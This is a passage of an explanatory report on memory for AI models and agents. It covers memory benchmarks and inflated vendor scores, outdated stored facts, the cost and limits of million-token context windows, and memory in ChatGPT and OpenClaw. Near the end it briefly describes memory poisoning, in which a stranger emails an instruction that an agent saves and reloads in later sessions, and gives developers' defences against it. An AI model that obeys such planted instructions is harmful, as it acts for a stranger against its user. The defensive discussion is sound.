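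LongMemEval has 500 questions about chats between a user and an assistant. They test five abilities: extracting a fact, combining sessions, reasoning about time, noticing that a fact has changed, and admitting that the chats don't contain the answer. The benchmark has seven question types because it separately tests recall of what the user said, what the assistant said and what the user prefers. The facts tend to come up in passing, for example, when a user who has bought a car asks for help with insurance. The standard version has about 50 sessions per question, and a longer one has 500 sessions, or 1.5 million tokens.

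In August 2024, ChatGPT's memory feature with GPT-4o scored 58 percent on a much easier version of the test, with three to six sessions. GPT-4o scored 92 percent when Wu and colleagues gave it the whole history to read. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important facts as the chat went on. Coze, a rival assistant, scored 33 percent with the same model and often failed to record what users mentioned indirectly.

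| Test | Length of history | Questions | Early score (2024) | Best published score, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 13,000 to 25,000 tokens | 1,540 | 41.4 (best retrieval method) | 94.7 |
| LongMemEval, standard version | About 115,000 tokens | 500 | 64.0 (GPT-4o reading everything) | 94.6 |
| BEAM, longest version | About 10 million tokens | 200 | Test not yet published | 59.8 |

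The early LoCoMo score comes from *Beyond Recall* (2026) and the recent figures from Wang's survey of published results.

Scores on LoCoMo have risen less than they appear to have. The 2024 score measured how many words an answer shared with the reference answer, whereas later work uses a language model that marks answers leniently. For the same reason, today's 94.7 isn't comparable with the 87.9 that people scored in 2024. An audit that Spencer cites found errors in 99 of the 1,540 reference answers, so a system that got everything right would score about 94 percent under a strict grader. But the grader in that audit accepted 63 percent of deliberately wrong answers. Small differences between scores are even less meaningful. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (2026) rescored one set of saved answers and found a gain of 2 points when it scored the whole reply, but no gain when it scored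 only the final answer line.

Many of the best scores also come from the companies that sell the systems. When OmniMemEval tested 14 systems under one set of rules, Mem0 scored 77.7 on LoCoMo against the 92.5 it had published, and Zep scored 63.8 against 94.7. The companies had used stronger models to write the answers, which explains part of the drop. When Wang replaced a small answering model with a stronger one that reasons before it answers, and left the memory unchanged, the score on LongMemEval rose by 9.6 points. Mnemon's own index of topics, dates and changed values had added 4.4 points. Some of the progress since 2024 therefore came from better models rather than better memory.

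Scores are lower on BEAM, where none of the systems in Wang's comparison reached 60. Its longest histories are nearly a hundred times the length of LongMemEval's standard ones, and it also tests whether a system follows old instructions, reports contradictions and summarizes whole conversations.

### Reading everything instead

LoCoMo's conversations fit easily into a modern context window, so an agent could pass the test without searching. *Convomem Benchmark* (Pakhomov, Nijkamp and Xiong, 2025) tests when searching becomes worthwhile. Its 75,336 questions cover facts stated by the user or the assistant, changed facts, preferences and implied connections, and some have no answer. In one example of an implied connection, a user mentions a broken ankle and weeks later asks what to do at the weekend.

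Loading the full history was consistently more accurate than using Mem0. On plain facts, the gap was 15 to 25 percentage points. On preferences, loading the full history got 77 to 90 percent of answers right, while Mem0 got 30 to 45 percent. The gap was nearly as wide on implied connections. Mem0 did worst when the facts were scattered. With 300 past conversations and six facts to combine, it got 25 percent of answers right, compared with 83 percent for the full history.

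But reading everything is slow and expensive. At 300 conversations, each answer took 23 seconds and cost up to 9 cents, while Mem0 took 3 to 7 seconds and cost about a tenth of a cent. Pakhomov and colleagues recommend loading everything for the first 30 conversations, consider it workable up to about 150, and suggest retrieval or a mix of the two after that. In one such mix, a model reads the history in blocks of ten conversations and passes on what looks relevant. At 300 conversations, this scored 7 points higher than loading the full history on implied connections that depended on one fact, but 8 points lower on those that depended on two.

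Mem0, the only commercial retrieval system in the comparison, has changed since then, so the gap has probably narrowed. Models also lose accuracy as their input grows (see the next section). Still, an hour of chat a day for four weeks comes to only about 100,000 tokens, which an agent with a long context window could already remember without retrieval. For a new user, retrieval mostly makes remembering cheaper and faster.

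### Rankings that change over nine weeks

Most tests measure memory once, but in July 2026 Spencer tested several memory designs repeatedly as the message history grew. A language model generated nine weeks of chats and emails from a script that listed facts about six fictional users and the dates between which each fact was true. Spencer asked the same kinds of question at weeks three, six and nine, and repeated each run three times.

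| Design | Week 3 | Week 6 | Week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited summary with a size limit | 81.2% | 79.6% | 78.4% |
| Vector search | 75.3% | 68.8% | 74.7% |
| Graph | 75.9% | 79.0% | 90.4% |
| Graph and event records, with an edited summary on top | 80.2% | 85.8% | 93.2% |
| Full history | 82.4% | 85.8% | 88.9% |
| No memory | 16.0% | 16.4% | 16.7% |

The edited summary started ahead of the graph and finished 12 points behind. It had to drop old material to stay within its limit, and its score on questions about the earliest weeks fell from 96 to 72 percent. Vector search kept everything but did about as badly on those questions, because it returned newer records on similar subjects instead of the old ones. Forgetting explains only part of the reversal, since 14.5 of the 17.3 points the graph gained on the summary between weeks three and nine came from the graph's own improvement.

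Under a second grading model from another company, the graph also overtook the summary for all six users, but the full history ranked first at week nine instead of the layered design. The study covered only six synthetic users, and Spencer publishes the layered design as a free software library, which is a possible conflict of interest. The full histories were also short, at most a little over 5,000 tokens, so the study provides little evidence about records that outgrow the context window. It does give a reason to distrust a ranking from a three-week trial when someone plans to use the assistant for years.

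### When a stored fact stops being true

The billing agent's note about Harlow will mislead it once Harlow drops its rule. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of outdated memory on a simulated agent that must pick the right tool for each kind of task. After a while, a different tool becomes the right one. The agent isn't told about the change and learns only whether each attempt worked. An agent that kept every old entry in memory did well until the change. Afterwards it succeeded on 21 percent of tasks, compared with 31 percent for an agent with no memory and 95 percent for one that withdrew entries once later results contradicted them.

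Zhou and colleagues also derive a condition for memory doing more harm than good. Let ξ be the chance that the search returns an outdated entry, η the chance that the agent follows it, and b the benefit from entries that are still true. Memory makes the agent worse when

ξ × η > b

If the search returns the old rule 60 percent of the time and the agent follows it in 70 percent of those cases, outdated notes cause the agent to fail 42 percent of the tasks. The notes help overall only if the accurate ones prevent more failures than that.

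Withdrawing an entry too readily would make memory useless, so their system keeps count. An entry with s confirmations and f contradictions has an estimated reliability of

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

and loses its place when this falls below 0.3. An entry with four confirmations would survive ten contradictions and go at the eleventh. That is very slow, so another rule looks only at recent results and removes the entry much sooner. Simply letting the newest entry replace the old one did not help here. The system stored only successful attempts, and an agent that keeps trying the old tool has few successes to store.

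These tests used a simple program in place of the language model, so the 21 percent shows what happens to an agent that trusts its notes. Real models follow their notes less strictly. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) tested Qwen2.5, an open-weight model, on 100 questions about facts that had changed. The model answered 19 correctly with no memory, 37 with the full store, which included old values, and 97 when it saw only the current statement. The prompts differed somewhat between these runs. Memory helped in this case, but outdated entries removed most of the possible gain.

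One change often makes other notes false. If Harlow moves its accounts department to another country, the currency, tax rate and contact in the notes may all be wrong, though nobody has mentioned them. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) tested a system that records which facts depend on which. The system scored 75 for consequences three or more steps away, on a 100-point scale that penalizes both missed consequences and false alarms. It scored 18 without the part that follows these dependencies, and a language model that reread the whole history scored 26.

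### Conflicting notes and true notes in the wrong place

Two entries can also conflict because one was never true. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) argues that a user's correction should replace an old entry, while a rumor or the assistant's own invention should not. A store can apply that rule only if it records where each entry came from, and many don't. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined the stores of two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. At least 86 percent of stored suggestions that the user had never accepted appeared as settled facts. Hermes kept outdated values after 27 to 47 percent of revisions. OpenJarvis preserved limits on where a fact applied, such as "for this project only", in at most 11 percent of cases.

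Spencer found a case in which a system had filed a user's permanent allergy under their current state of health. When the user caught a cold, the system replaced the allergy entry with the cold, even though the updating had worked as designed.

A memory can also be accurate and on topic but wrong to use. *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from public tests. One question is what Monica chose at the market, and the search returns a note about trout and greens that belongs to a Dr. Ellison. Another is what departure date to put in an out-of-office reply, and the search returns March 7, although a later message had restored the original date of March 14. In a third case, the user had asked the assistant to forget details about a phone battery, but the search returned them anyway. Deleting every old value would not solve this, because answering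 a question about how someone's medication schedule has changed requires all of them.

Accuracy scores can miss these errors. A system may appear to avoid a forbidden note only because its search failed to find it, and a model may receive another person's note and still answer correctly. One easy fix is to limit the search to the right person's records, which raised the share of needed passages found in the top twenty results from 43 to 53 percent. Models that screened for unsuitable notes from the text alone did much worse, because they couldn't catch violations without also rejecting too many needed notes.

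### Recall scores and finished work

A high recall score is evidence that a system stored a fact and can find it when a question points to it. Some work needs little more, such as telling a customer what a colleague promised last week. But in most jobs nobody asks the question, and the memory systems in Li and colleagues' nut-allergy tests seldom supplied a fact without being asked. A user who checks an assistant's memory with direct questions therefore won't learn whether it supplies facts unprompted.

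Spencer also cites MemoryArena, a 2026 test in which later tasks depend on earlier ones. Agents with nearly perfect scores on LoCoMo did badly when they had to use their memories to make a series of decisions. A later section covers tests of workplace experience, which go further in testing whether agents can use what they remember.

Notes can even make an agent worse at a skill. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) studied agents that practice tasks such as building towers of blocks and write down what they learn. Some performed worse after thirty hours than at the start. One had written that placing blocks did not stack them reliably and that it should throw them instead. It would have scored perfectly on a test of whether it remembered this belief, but it built significantly taller towers after the researchers erased the belief from its file.

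*MemoSync* (2026) studied developers who used a coding agent over four sessions, which is closer to ordinary work. The agent working alone, without memory, earned about 50 percent of the available points. Developers whose agent had automatic memory earned 47.7 percent, those who kept a plain file of notes earned 51.1 percent, and those who confirmed what the agent should remember and where each note applied earned 59.8 percent. The ten-point gain over the agent alone is only suggestive, because that agent had one attempt and no human help, and the researchers did not test the differences from it for statistical significance. The gain also depended on developers helping to manage the memory, which the agent should do itself under the missing-piece argument.

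## Context windows of a million tokens and more

Retrieval usually fails because the search returns the wrong passages. A window long enough for the whole record would remove the need to select passages, so the billing agent could reread all four months of its work before writing to Harlow. Windows have grown enough since 2020 to make this a serious alternative to a separate memory, though a full window is expensive and models use some of its contents better than others.

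### From 2,000 tokens to twelve million

In 2020 GPT-3 could take in about 2,000 tokens, or roughly three pages. By late 2023 GPT-4 Turbo could take in 128,000. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Patel contrasts this growth with the slower years that followed. Google made the largest single step with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which went to early testers in February 2024. It could process a million tokens, up from 32,000 for earlier Gemini models, according to Google's *What is a long context window?*. OpenAI's windows had been doubling about every seven months. At that pace, they would have reached a million tokens in the summer of 2025, so by AI Impacts' method Gemini 1.5 Pro was nearly a year and a half ahead of that trend in length, though not necessarily in value.

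| Model | Year | Window (tokens) | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | About 2,000 | Released |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2023 | 128,000 | Released |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 1 million | Released; Google kept back a version with 10 million |
| LTM-2-mini | 2024 | 100 million | Research prototype |
| SubQ | 2026 | 12 million | Commercial launch in May |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2026 | 1 million | Released |
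| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 1,050,000 | Released |
| Gemini 4 models | 2026 | 1,048,576 | Released |

Other companies have since matched Google's context windows, but flagship models have stayed at about a million tokens. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was current, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, wrote that context lengths were growing thirtyfold a year. One more year at that rate would have brought windows of 30 million tokens. The largest commercial window is probably the 12 million tokens of SubQ, a model from the startup Subquadratic. Harvey (2026), in *Subquadratic Launches SubQ, a 12M-Token AI Model for Long-Context Tasks*, describes SubQ as costing about a fifth as much as frontier models. LTM-2-mini, from the coding company Magic, had a window large enough to hold about 750 novels, but LLM Reference's *Concepts & capability filters* lists it as a prototype that Magic never released.

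The window also has to hold the model's answer, so OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a maximum input of 922,000 tokens. Many people have much less. AI Toolbox (2026), which sells add-ons for chatbots, reports that Google's Gemini app gives people without a paid plan 32,000 tokens, no more than the early Gemini models had.

Before context windows reached this size, users had to split up very long documents, summarize the parts or search for the relevant pages. With a million tokens, a user can load a 1,500-page manual, a medium-sized software project or dozens of research papers and ask about all of it together. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that model family, describes models that can also process up to three hours of video. The most useful new questions are about the material as a whole, such as where a manual contradicts itself. Retrieval handles these poorly because no single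 passage resembles the question.

### Why length costs money

A language model relates words to one another through a step called attention. For each token, the model computes a query, a key and a value, each of them a list of numbers. It compares the token's query with the key of every token up to that point, and the closer the match, the more that token's value counts. For token i, the result is

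output(i) = w(i,1) v₁ + w(i,2) v₂ + … + w(i,i) vᵢ

where each v is a value and the weights w add up to 1. The weight on token j is proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d), with q for the query, k for the key and d for the number of entries in each.

Attention needs n(n + 1)/2 comparisons for a text of n tokens, and the model repeats them in every layer. That is about 500,000 comparisons per layer for a thousand tokens and 500 billion for a million. Doubling the text roughly quadruples this part of the work. The rest grows only in proportion to the text, so attention is a small part of the total computation for a short prompt and most of it for a very long one.

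The keys and values also take up space. Computing them afresh for every new word would be wasteful, so the provider keeps them in the memory of its processors, in what engineers call the KV cache. Its size per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, has 126 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head, at 2 bytes each. This comes to about half a megabyte per token. A million tokens would need 516 gigabytes, which is more than six of Nvidia's H100 processors can hold, for a single user. At 100 million tokens the formula gives about 645 processors, close to the 638 in a statement by Magic that Willison (2024) quotes. Magic said its own design needed a small fraction of one.

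OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for *GPT-6 Astra*, and doubles the rate for the whole request if the prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. A prompt of 900,000 tokens therefore costs $18, while the 3,800 tokens that Wang's retrieval system supplies would cost 4 cents. OpenAI bills an agent's whole context again at every step, so even with the 90 percent discount for cached text, a hundred steps of 900,000 tokens each would cost $180.

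Amodei told Patel that longer windows are "an engineering and inference problem" and need no new research. He added that quality may suffer if a developer trains a model on short texts and then serves it to customers with long prompts. Patel pointed out that training on longer texts means fewer examples for the same amount of computing.

### Half an hour of screen work or ten days of text

How much work experience fits in a million tokens? Epoch AI first supposes that an agent records a computer screen, with 250 tokens per image and two images per second:

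1,000,000 / (250 × 2) = 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes

The second estimate counts only text and speech. A person reads perhaps 30,000 tokens a day, about three research papers. Six hours of thinking at the speed of speech, 125 words a minute, would add 45,000 words, or 60,000 tokens. Epoch AI rounds the total up to 100,000 tokens a day, or about 35 million a year.

| Window (tokens) | Screen recording | Text and speech |
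|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 33 minutes | 10 days |
| 12 million | 6.7 hours | 4 months |
| 35 million | 19 hours | 1 year |
| 10 billion | 231 days | 274 years |

The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 400, so how much experience fits in a context window depends mostly on what the record has to contain. The screen estimate probably assumes more frequent images than an agent needs. The 231 days, which Epoch AI calls eight months, include nights, and the same number of hours would cover nearly three years of eight-hour working days. Most office screens change little from one second to the next, and at one image every ten seconds, a million tokens would last eleven hours. But 250 tokens is not much for a screen full of small text, and Epoch AI concedes that the real number may be higher.

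The text estimate counts 360 days of work a year, which is too many. A larger problem is that it measures how much a person reads and thinks, and agents get through text far faster. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the model used about 100,000 tokens per attempt at a mathematical olympiad problem when set to reason at length. Epoch AI estimates that a person takes a whole working day to get through that much. An agent that kept all its reasoning could fill 35 million tokens in weeks.

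### Advertised length and usable length

A model can accept a million tokens without being able to use them all. The best-known early evidence is *Lost in the Middle* (2023). Liu and colleagues gave models a question and 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered about 76 percent of questions correctly when the right document came first, 54 percent when it came tenth and 63 percent when it came last. It got 56 percent with no documents, so supplying them didn't help when the answer was in the middle. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that later work found the same pattern in questions that require several facts, and a larger drop in languages other than English.

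This problem has largely disappeared for simple questions. The standard check is the needle-in-a-haystack test, where a researcher hides one sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks the model for the fact in it. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash finds the sentence with high accuracy wherever it is, even when the text nearly fills the window. Google Cloud's *Long context* advertises accuracy above 99 percent.

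But a working agent seldom needs to find just one sentence that stands out from the text around it. Suppose Harlow has sent eight order numbers over the year, and the agent needs the one that applied in May. All eight messages look alike, so the model has to keep track of their sequence as well as their content. MRCR v2 tests this with a long conversation in which the user makes the same request several times, usually eight, and the model must reproduce its reply to a specified one. *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (Google DeepMind, July 2026) reports that the model scored 91.8 percent on conversations of up to 128,000 tokens and 54.0 percent at a million, compared with 77.3 and 26.6 percent for the earlier Gemini 3.5 Flash. The first figure in each pair is an average that includes shorter conversations, which makes the drop look somewhat steeper than it is. Comparisons between companies are less reliable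 because they run the test with different settings, according to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026).

Other questions depend on many facts. If the owner asks how many of her fifty clients require an order number, an agent that finds any one client's rule 99 percent of the time will find all fifty only about 61 percent of the time, assuming its misses are independent. The OOLONG benchmark contains questions of this kind, which require counting and combining items from across a long text. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) notes that frontier models have nearly mastered RULER, an older suite made up mostly of needle tests, but not OOLONG.

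GraphWalks tests whether a model can follow a chain of facts. It fills the context window with a network of randomly named points and the arrows between them. In the easier task, the model lists every point with an arrow leading to a given point. In the harder task, it lists every point exactly a given number of steps away, so if it misses a point at the first step, it also misses any points reached only through it. Anthropic published these scores in June 2026, on a 100-point scale that penalizes both missing and wrong points.

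| Task | Length (tokens) | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct arrows | 256,000 | 99.96 | 99.3 | 90.1 |
| Direct arrows | 1 million | 97.5 | 83.3 | 58.5 |
| Several steps | 256,000 | 91.1 | 85.9 | 73.7 |
| Several steps | 1 million | 79.4 | 68.1 | 45.4 |

Every model did worse with the longer text, though the stronger models declined less. Difficulty matters as well as length. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, mostly on tasks 128,000 tokens long, which is well within their limits. Several did well on the easy versions, but performance "uniformly crashes" as the tasks get harder. The length a model can handle therefore depends on the task, and a model that can find a sentence anywhere in a million tokens may still miscount items in a text a tenth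 as long.

The newest test, ProgramBench, is closer to real work. An agent gets a finished program and its documentation, but not its source code, and has to write code that behaves the same way. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) uses ProgramBench to measure long context, and some runs fill the whole million tokens. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6 percent of the hidden tests, compared with 86.3 percent for Fable 5. This is good evidence that a model can do long, connected work within one window. But the score depends on programming skill as well as use of the window, and it doesn't show how much Fable 5.1's performance drops as the window fills.

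### Could a long window replace memory?

The case for long context windows starts with how much models learn from the text in front of them. Amodei told Patel this was like human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term", and estimated that a million tokens can amount to days of such learning. He mentioned longer windows as one route to models that learn on the job, though he thinks AI could earn trillions of dollars without that ability. When Patel asked about his video editors, who take months to learn his taste, Amodei imagined an AI that would study the earlier interviews, the history of edits and the reactions on Twitter, question the staff, and then do the work. On this view, a new employee needs six months partly because people read slowly.

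Keeping the whole record in the window also avoids the worst failures of retrieval. In Li and colleagues' nut-allergy tests, the model usually applied a fact that was already in its window. No one has to decide in advance what to write down, either. A mistake and its correction both stay in the window, and Epoch AI suggests that the model could use such corrections on later problems. When idle, the model might also review the record and write a better-organized version for later use.

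Cost is the most obvious objection. No flagship model accepts the 35 million tokens of Epoch AI's working year, but at today's basic rate of $10 per million, reading them once would cost $350. Rereading them from the cache would cost $35 for each further step, so a hundred steps a day would come to $3,500, far more than a bookkeeper earns in a day. Google had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a window of 10 million tokens and, according to Epoch AI, chose not to release it because it was too expensive to run. Prices may well fall a great deal, particularly if designs like SubQ's work as advertised. But retrieval would get cheaper too, and most invoices need only a few lines from the record.

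Some of the knowledge a job requires is never written down. Epoch AI admits that a text summary loses much of how people actually do a task, but replies that a bigger window needs less summarizing and can also hold images and sound. It also suggests training a KV cache directly, so that it holds a denser record than words could. These proposals help only where a recording exists. The firm's mailbox contains Harlow's complaint, but not the bookkeeper's reason for telephoning one client and emailing another. Few jobs leave as complete a record as programming. Patel argued that programmers are unusually lucky because the codebase works as an outside memory, and Amodei replied that a model can read it in place of months of learning.

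More history can also make a model perform worse. Epoch AI reports that models in long conversations can give so much weight to their earlier mistakes that users prefer to start a new chat. Doing so discards the mistakes along with everything useful the model had picked up.

The most basic difficulty is that even a very long window empties when the session ends, and a saved copy of its text is itself persistent memory. The text is easy to store, since a million tokens of English take up only a few megabytes, but the KV cache, which is the model's processed version of that text, would be about a hundred thousand times larger on a model like Llama 3.1 405B. Providers therefore don't keep it for long. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists prices for caching text for five minutes or an hour, so an agent that resumes work the next morning normally pays to have the model read everything again.

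A long window thus removes the need to search, but it has drawbacks, and an agent still needs to store information outside it. The companies that sell million-token windows seem to agree. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it gave its coding agent, Codex, a new way to preserve and retrieve context once the window fills. Anthropic advertises that Claude Fable 5 produces better work when it can use its own notes.

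## Memory in personal assistants

ChatGPT has kept notes on its users between sessions since 2024, and OpenAI has overhauled that memory twice since then. Each overhaul reached a very large audience, so ChatGPT is a good place to check whether better memory makes an assistant much more valuable. Another is OpenClaw, a free personal agent that keeps its memory in text files and spread very quickly in early 2026.

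### From a list of facts to a written profile

OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT with a small share of users in February 2024, launched it that April, and by September offered it to free, paying and business customers. This first version kept a list of separate facts. ChatGPT added to the list only during a conversation, either when users asked it to remember something or when it picked up details itself. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) gives examples such as owning a coffee shop and having a toddler who loves jellyfish. According to a post with the same title by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI gave the model a tool named "bio", and whatever the model sent to it appeared in the context window of later conversations.

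The main difficulty was deciding what to write down, though the notes also went out of date. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a post from June 2026, says that the model relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. OpenAI compares the result to talking with someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else.

In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations as well as the list. A background process, the first version of what OpenAI calls dreaming, collected insights from the chat history for later replies, so users no longer had to ask ChatGPT to remember things. Unlike the items on the list, these insights could change as the conversations did. Paying users got this version first, and in June free users got a lighter one that provided only short-term continuity. OpenAI says dreaming and the list together brought a "step-function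 improvement" in personalization, but that dreaming was never good enough to work alone.

The version released in June 2026 doesn't need the list, though some users can switch back to it. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, it keeps a prose profile with categories such as work, hobbies and travel. The background process revises the profile over time, so in August a note that the user is going to Singapore in July changes to say that the user went. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* adds that on some plans memory can also use stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT doesn't search all this before every reply, only when context seems likely to improve the answer. It can therefore miss a relevant fact by not looking, as the coding agents in *Delivery, Not Storage* usually did.

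Claude and Gemini differ mainly in what they search and how they divide it up. In 2025 Anthropic let Claude search a user's old chats on request, then added a separate summary for each project so that details from one don't turn up in another. Google already holds many people's mail and photos, and in early 2026 it began letting Gemini draw on them with the user's permission.

### What users got from it

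In one of OpenAI's examples, an underwater photographer asks what to buy so that the camera can control the flash automatically. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general shopping list and leaves the photographer to work out which parts fit together. With memory, it names the camera, the housing and the two kinds of flash the photographer owns, recommends one trigger, and warns that probably no single trigger will work fully with both.

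The second answer is clearly better, but the photographer could have gotten it by typing four product names. Memory saves about a minute, much as it would save the bookkeeper from adding order numbers. Memory is harder to replace in another example. A user asks ChatGPT to plan a few free days in Singapore, and it suggests restaurants with proper tables for the first night because the user dislikes cramped seating. Few people would think to mention that when asking for an itinerary.

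OpenAI also tested the two dreaming versions on three kinds of question. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the scores.

| What OpenAI tested | 2025 version | 2026 version | Failures in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts about the user | 67.9% | 82.8% | About 1 in 6 |
| Following preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% | About 2 in 7 |
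| Staying correct as time passes | 52.2% | 75.1% | About 1 in 4 |

These are large gains for one year, but OpenAI measured them on its own tests, which it built from requests that depend on knowing something about the user. The scores therefore don't measure how often people make such requests, or how much ChatGPT has improved at other tasks.

The remaining errors can be annoying. OpenAI illustrates a stale memory with a user who has returned home to California and asks for takeout that is still open, and ChatGPT suggests restaurants in Singapore. A memory can also be true but unwelcome, and OpenAI gives "don't bring up Stan again" as a typical instruction. Users can now mark a topic so that ChatGPT mentions it less, but none of the three tests measures how often it brings up true but unwelcome memories.

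Evidence from ordinary use is thin. In December 2025 ChatGPT had about 800 million users by OpenAI's count, and Gemini had recently passed 650 million, according to The Independent's *OpenAI boss Sam Altman predicts next big AI breakthrough*. ChatGPT's share of the market for AI apps had fallen from 87 to 71 percent in a year, while Google's had risen from about 5 to more than 15. (These can't be shares of users, because 800 million against 650 million would give ChatGPT only 55 percent even if it had no other rivals.)

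ChatGPT gained access to past chats that same year. Its falling share suggests that this did not make it far more valuable than its competitors, but Google was also adding memory to Gemini and released a much stronger model, Gemini 3, in November. Growth in ChatGPT's total users is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI kept releasing better models and other features between memory versions.

Retention would be a better measure than the number of users, but OpenAI's announcements of the three versions don't report it. A rise in retention would still be ambiguous, because customers might stay to keep their history even if the assistant did no more of their work than before. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz points out in *I Spoke With Sam Altman* that people would find it very hard to leave an assistant that remembers almost everything about them.

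Comparing an assistant with memory on and off would isolate the effect of memory. The *MemoSync* experiment with software developers came fairly close to this and found no gain from automatic memory.

### OpenClaw and its text files

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, sends its requests to an outside language model such as Claude or GPT, and takes instructions through ordinary messaging apps. Its memory consists of plain text files, as OpenClaw's *Memory overview* explains.

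| File | What it holds | When the model sees it |
|---|---|---|
| User file | Preferences, relationships, current projects | At the start of each session |
| Long-term memory | Lasting facts and decisions | At the start of each session |
| Daily notes | Observations and session summaries | Today's and yesterday's at the start of a new session; older ones through search |
| Dream diary | A record of background consolidation | Written for the user to review |

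Before compaction, OpenClaw runs a hidden turn that reminds the model to save anything important. A scheduled process, also called dreaming, later moves notes from the daily files into long-term memory if they have come up often enough and in varied enough searches. The developer Manton Reece (2026) called the file-based approach of OpenClaw and OpenAI's Codex "fairly transparent". Text files are also easy to move, and OpenClaw can import notes from Codex and Claude Code, which weakens the lock-in that Kantrowitz describes.

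OpenClaw had its basic memory design before it became famous. Its *Memory* (2026) shows that by January 12 the agent kept a daily log and read the last two days of it at the start of a session. *Agents Unleashed* traces the surge in interest to a late January post on the technology site Hacker News, after which Google searches for OpenClaw overtook those for Claude Code. The launch of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, brought more publicity at about the same time.

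By February 15, OpenClaw had 196,000 stars, which are one-click bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub (Willison, 2026). The count passed 360,000 in May and reached about 388,000 by August 26, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. The project therefore gained about 2,400 stars a day in its first twelve weeks and roughly 300 a day over the summer. Stars record interest rather than use, so the slowdown doesn't mean that people stopped using the software.

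*ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying AI agents, reports that OpenClaw had more than 3 million monthly users and 500,000 running copies in April 2026. That is about six users per copy, which is odd for a personal assistant unless many people share one or the two figures count different things. Neither figure shows how many people who tried OpenClaw in February were still using it in the summer. *ASTELD* also warns against treating GitHub stars as a measure of business adoption, since OpenClaw lacked the support contracts and regulatory compliance that large companies require.

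### What else OpenClaw offered

GitHub calls OpenClaw the fastest-growing project in its history, so its popularity was probably a real break from the trend, but crediting memory for that is much harder. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), agents of this type can work with a user's files, run commands, handle email and calendars, and act through the user's other accounts. They can also install skills written by strangers or change their own code. All Things Open's *OpenClaw* attributes the appeal to "everything around" the model, which includes memory and much else.

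Users' comments include both praise and complaints. One user quoted in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) wrote that "the biggest unlock was letting the agent improve its own environment." Another complained that an agent had used 2.88 million tokens in half an hour on jobs such as playing a song and changing the volume. Others praised a setup guide, or liked being able to inspect the agent's memory and tool calls in one app. *Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition--Affect--Conation Framework* (March 2026) noted that research on why people accept OpenClaw was still limited.

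Memory and access to accounts probably make each other more useful. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) describes an assistant that follows conversations on Slack and WhatsApp and keeps track of what its user has promised to do. It needs access to read the messages and memory to recall on Tuesday a promise made on Monday. Testing the assistant with and without either one could therefore show a large effect, and the two effects would not sum to the effect of having both.

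The timing suggests that access was newer than memory. ChatGPT had offered memory to a huge audience since 2024, but without anything like OpenClaw's freedom to act on a user's computer. Auto-GPT combined a memory store with some freedom to act in 2023, but it depended on GPT-4, which was far less capable than the models available by 2026. With those newer models, a simple daily log was enough memory for OpenClaw. This suggests that memory was one of several things a useful personal agent needed, and perhaps one of the easier ones to supply.

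Tools still matter when memory is in place. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), by the makers of Fo, a rival to OpenClaw, compares the two assistants on the same tasks with the same access to mail, a Google account and a browser. The paper attributes part of the difference in results to OpenClaw's smaller set of tools. As installed, for instance, OpenClaw summarizes new email but never replies.

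Combining memory with access also makes mistakes more serious. A chatbot with an outdated record of its user's location might recommend the wrong restaurant, but an agent with an outdated note might send a message or make a payment by mistake. OpenClaw's developers therefore advise users to record when a permission expires and who gave it, and to rely on separate approval settings to prevent actions that must not happen. They also keep material from untrusted sources out of long-term memory. Otherwise a stranger could email an instruction that the agent might save and load at the start of every later session.

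### Altman's remark that memory is "very crude"

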